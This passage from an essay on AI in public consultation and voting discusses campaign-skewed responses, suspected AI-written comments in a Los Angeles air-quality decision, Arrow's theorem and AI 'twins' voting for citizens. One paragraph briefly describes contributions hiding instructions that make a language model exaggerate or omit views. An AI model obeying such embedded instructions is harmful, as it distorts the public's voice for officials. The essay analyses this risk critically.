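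Even perfect sorting would not reveal what the public wants, because the people who respond are not a cross-section of the public. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, received 48,345 of its 50,114 responses through four campaigns by pressure groups and 1,605 through the official website. The campaigns' supporters have as much right to be heard as anyone else, but counting every response equally gives the most influence to the organisations with the longest mailing lists. The commission combined campaign answers with the others where the questions matched and reported the rest separately. Its experts themselves read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups.

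AI also makes it easy to produce thousands of differently worded letters. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against a plan to charge fees on new gas heaters. Opponents had sent it more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The agency normally receives only a handful of comments on an item. Planning Magazine reported that its staff contacted about 175 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything.

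Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The board also had other reasons to hesitate, since almost 40 local governments opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court. Nobody can say whether the comments changed the result, but the plan would have passed if two members had switched sides.

A system that took its goals straight from the comments would be much easier to mislead. If 1,000 people write in favour of a rule and 600 write against it, someone could create a majority against it by adding 500 fake objections. This is Goodhart's law again, with the number of comments as the measure.

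Chris Schmitz, a researcher in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that an obvious defence is to let each citizen respond only once. Officials would then have to check people's identities, which might discourage some from taking part. Limiting responses also wouldn't prevent an attack on the AI itself. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies contributions with hidden instructions that make a language model exaggerate some views or leave others out. One such message could do more damage than thousands of ordinary fake responses. A government can reduce all these risks by choosing people at random and asking them directly, as a good opinion poll does.

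### Three voters and three budgets

Even if an AI system solved all these problems and knew exactly how everyone ranked every possible budget, it would still need a way to combine the rankings, and majority voting doesn't always provide one. In this example, three voters rank three budgets, each prioritizing a different service.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
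| Ana | Schools | Hospitals | Roads |
| Ben | Hospitals | Roads | Schools |
| Carla | Roads | Schools | Hospitals |

Ana and Carla prefer schools to hospitals, Ana and Ben prefer hospitals to roads, and Ben and Carla prefer roads to schools. Each budget therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle.

If the three vote between two budgets and then between the winner and the remaining budget, the order decides the result. If they start with schools and hospitals, schools wins and then loses to roads. If they start with hospitals and roads, hospitals wins and then loses to schools. The budget left out of the first vote always wins, so a person or an AI that sets the order can choose the outcome.

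The economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. Arrow looked for a method of turning individual rankings into a collective one that would meet these conditions (in their later, standard form):

- It works for any rankings that people might have, and always produces a complete ranking with no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
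- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails the first condition because of the circle. A method that gives points for first, second and third place avoids circles but fails the third condition, since a change in people's opinion of roads can reverse the order of schools and hospitals. The Habermas Machine's counting method fails it too, so adding a draft can change which of the existing drafts wins.

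The theorem does not show that circles are common. If people disagree only about how much to spend, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their own ideal, the middle voter's ideal budget can't lose a majority vote. In Koster's experiment, the AI's rule beat every rival it faced overall, so the winner was not part of a circle. Majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions when there are only two options, but somebody has to choose those options.

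Arrow's theorem also applies only to methods that use rankings alone. An AI system might be able to estimate how strongly people feel as well. Suppose it gives these scores out of 10, which fit the same rankings.

| Voter | Schools | Hospitals | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 13 |

Hospitals now wins easily. Adding up scores never produces a circle, and it meets the other conditions if those are restated in terms of scores instead of rankings. But it gives people a reason to exaggerate. If Carla claims a score of 10 for schools and 0 for hospitals, schools wins by 20 to 19, which Carla prefers. An AI that inferred scores from behaviour would be harder to fool than one that asked for them.

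More fundamentally, the scores have no common unit. If the system multiplied all of Carla's scores by ten, they would still predict the same choices for her, but roads would win with 103 points to 70 for schools. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she cares ten times as much as Ana. Willingness to pay provides a common unit but gives rich people more influence. In one of Aarau's voting formats, each voter had ten points to distribute, which treats everyone's total strength of feeling as equal. That seems fair to me, but it is a judgement about fairness, much like choosing a social welfare function, and it can't be derived from data on people's choices.

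### Predicted consent

People's stated preferences can change with the wording of a question, so an AI system that learns them also has to decide which version to learn. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One response was chosen by 72 per cent of people when it was described as certain to save 200, but by only 22 per cent when it was described as certain to let 400 die. A system trained on either set of answers would predict responses to that wording well, but neither set shows which answer a government should follow.

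Debate changes people's minds for better reasons. Tessler's participants often changed their views after the discussion, so a twin trained on their earlier opinions would have voted for positions they no longer held. Training the twin on their later opinions would make its votes depend partly on who led the discussion and which facts came up. If twins did most of the voting, people would have fewer reasons to hold such discussions. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

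Even a perfect prediction would not be consent. If you know that your neighbour would lend you their car, you still have to ask before you take it. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient based on what the patient would probably want, but only because they can't ask, whereas a government can usually ask its public. Voting also gives people a chance to reconsider and to choose differently than predicted.

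Hidalgo's supporters can reasonably reply that people could consent to having a twin. People who choose a twin, can see how it votes and can overrule it have delegated a decision, much as voters do when they elect a representative, so its vote would have real authority for them. The Brazilian results suggest that a twin might also follow a person's views more closely than a party programme does.

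That authority doesn't extend to people who never chose a twin. Majumdar and colleagues exclude people who abstain deliberately, since they might not want AI to vote for them, but officials may not know why someone hasn't voted. Consent also weakens if a twin votes automatically and its owner hasn't checked its decisions for years. A city could require people to confirm each vote, but that would take up much of the time that twins are supposed to save. It could also use the twins' predictions to find the questions that divide residents most, and put those to a real vote. The council would decide the rest and answer for those decisions at the next election.
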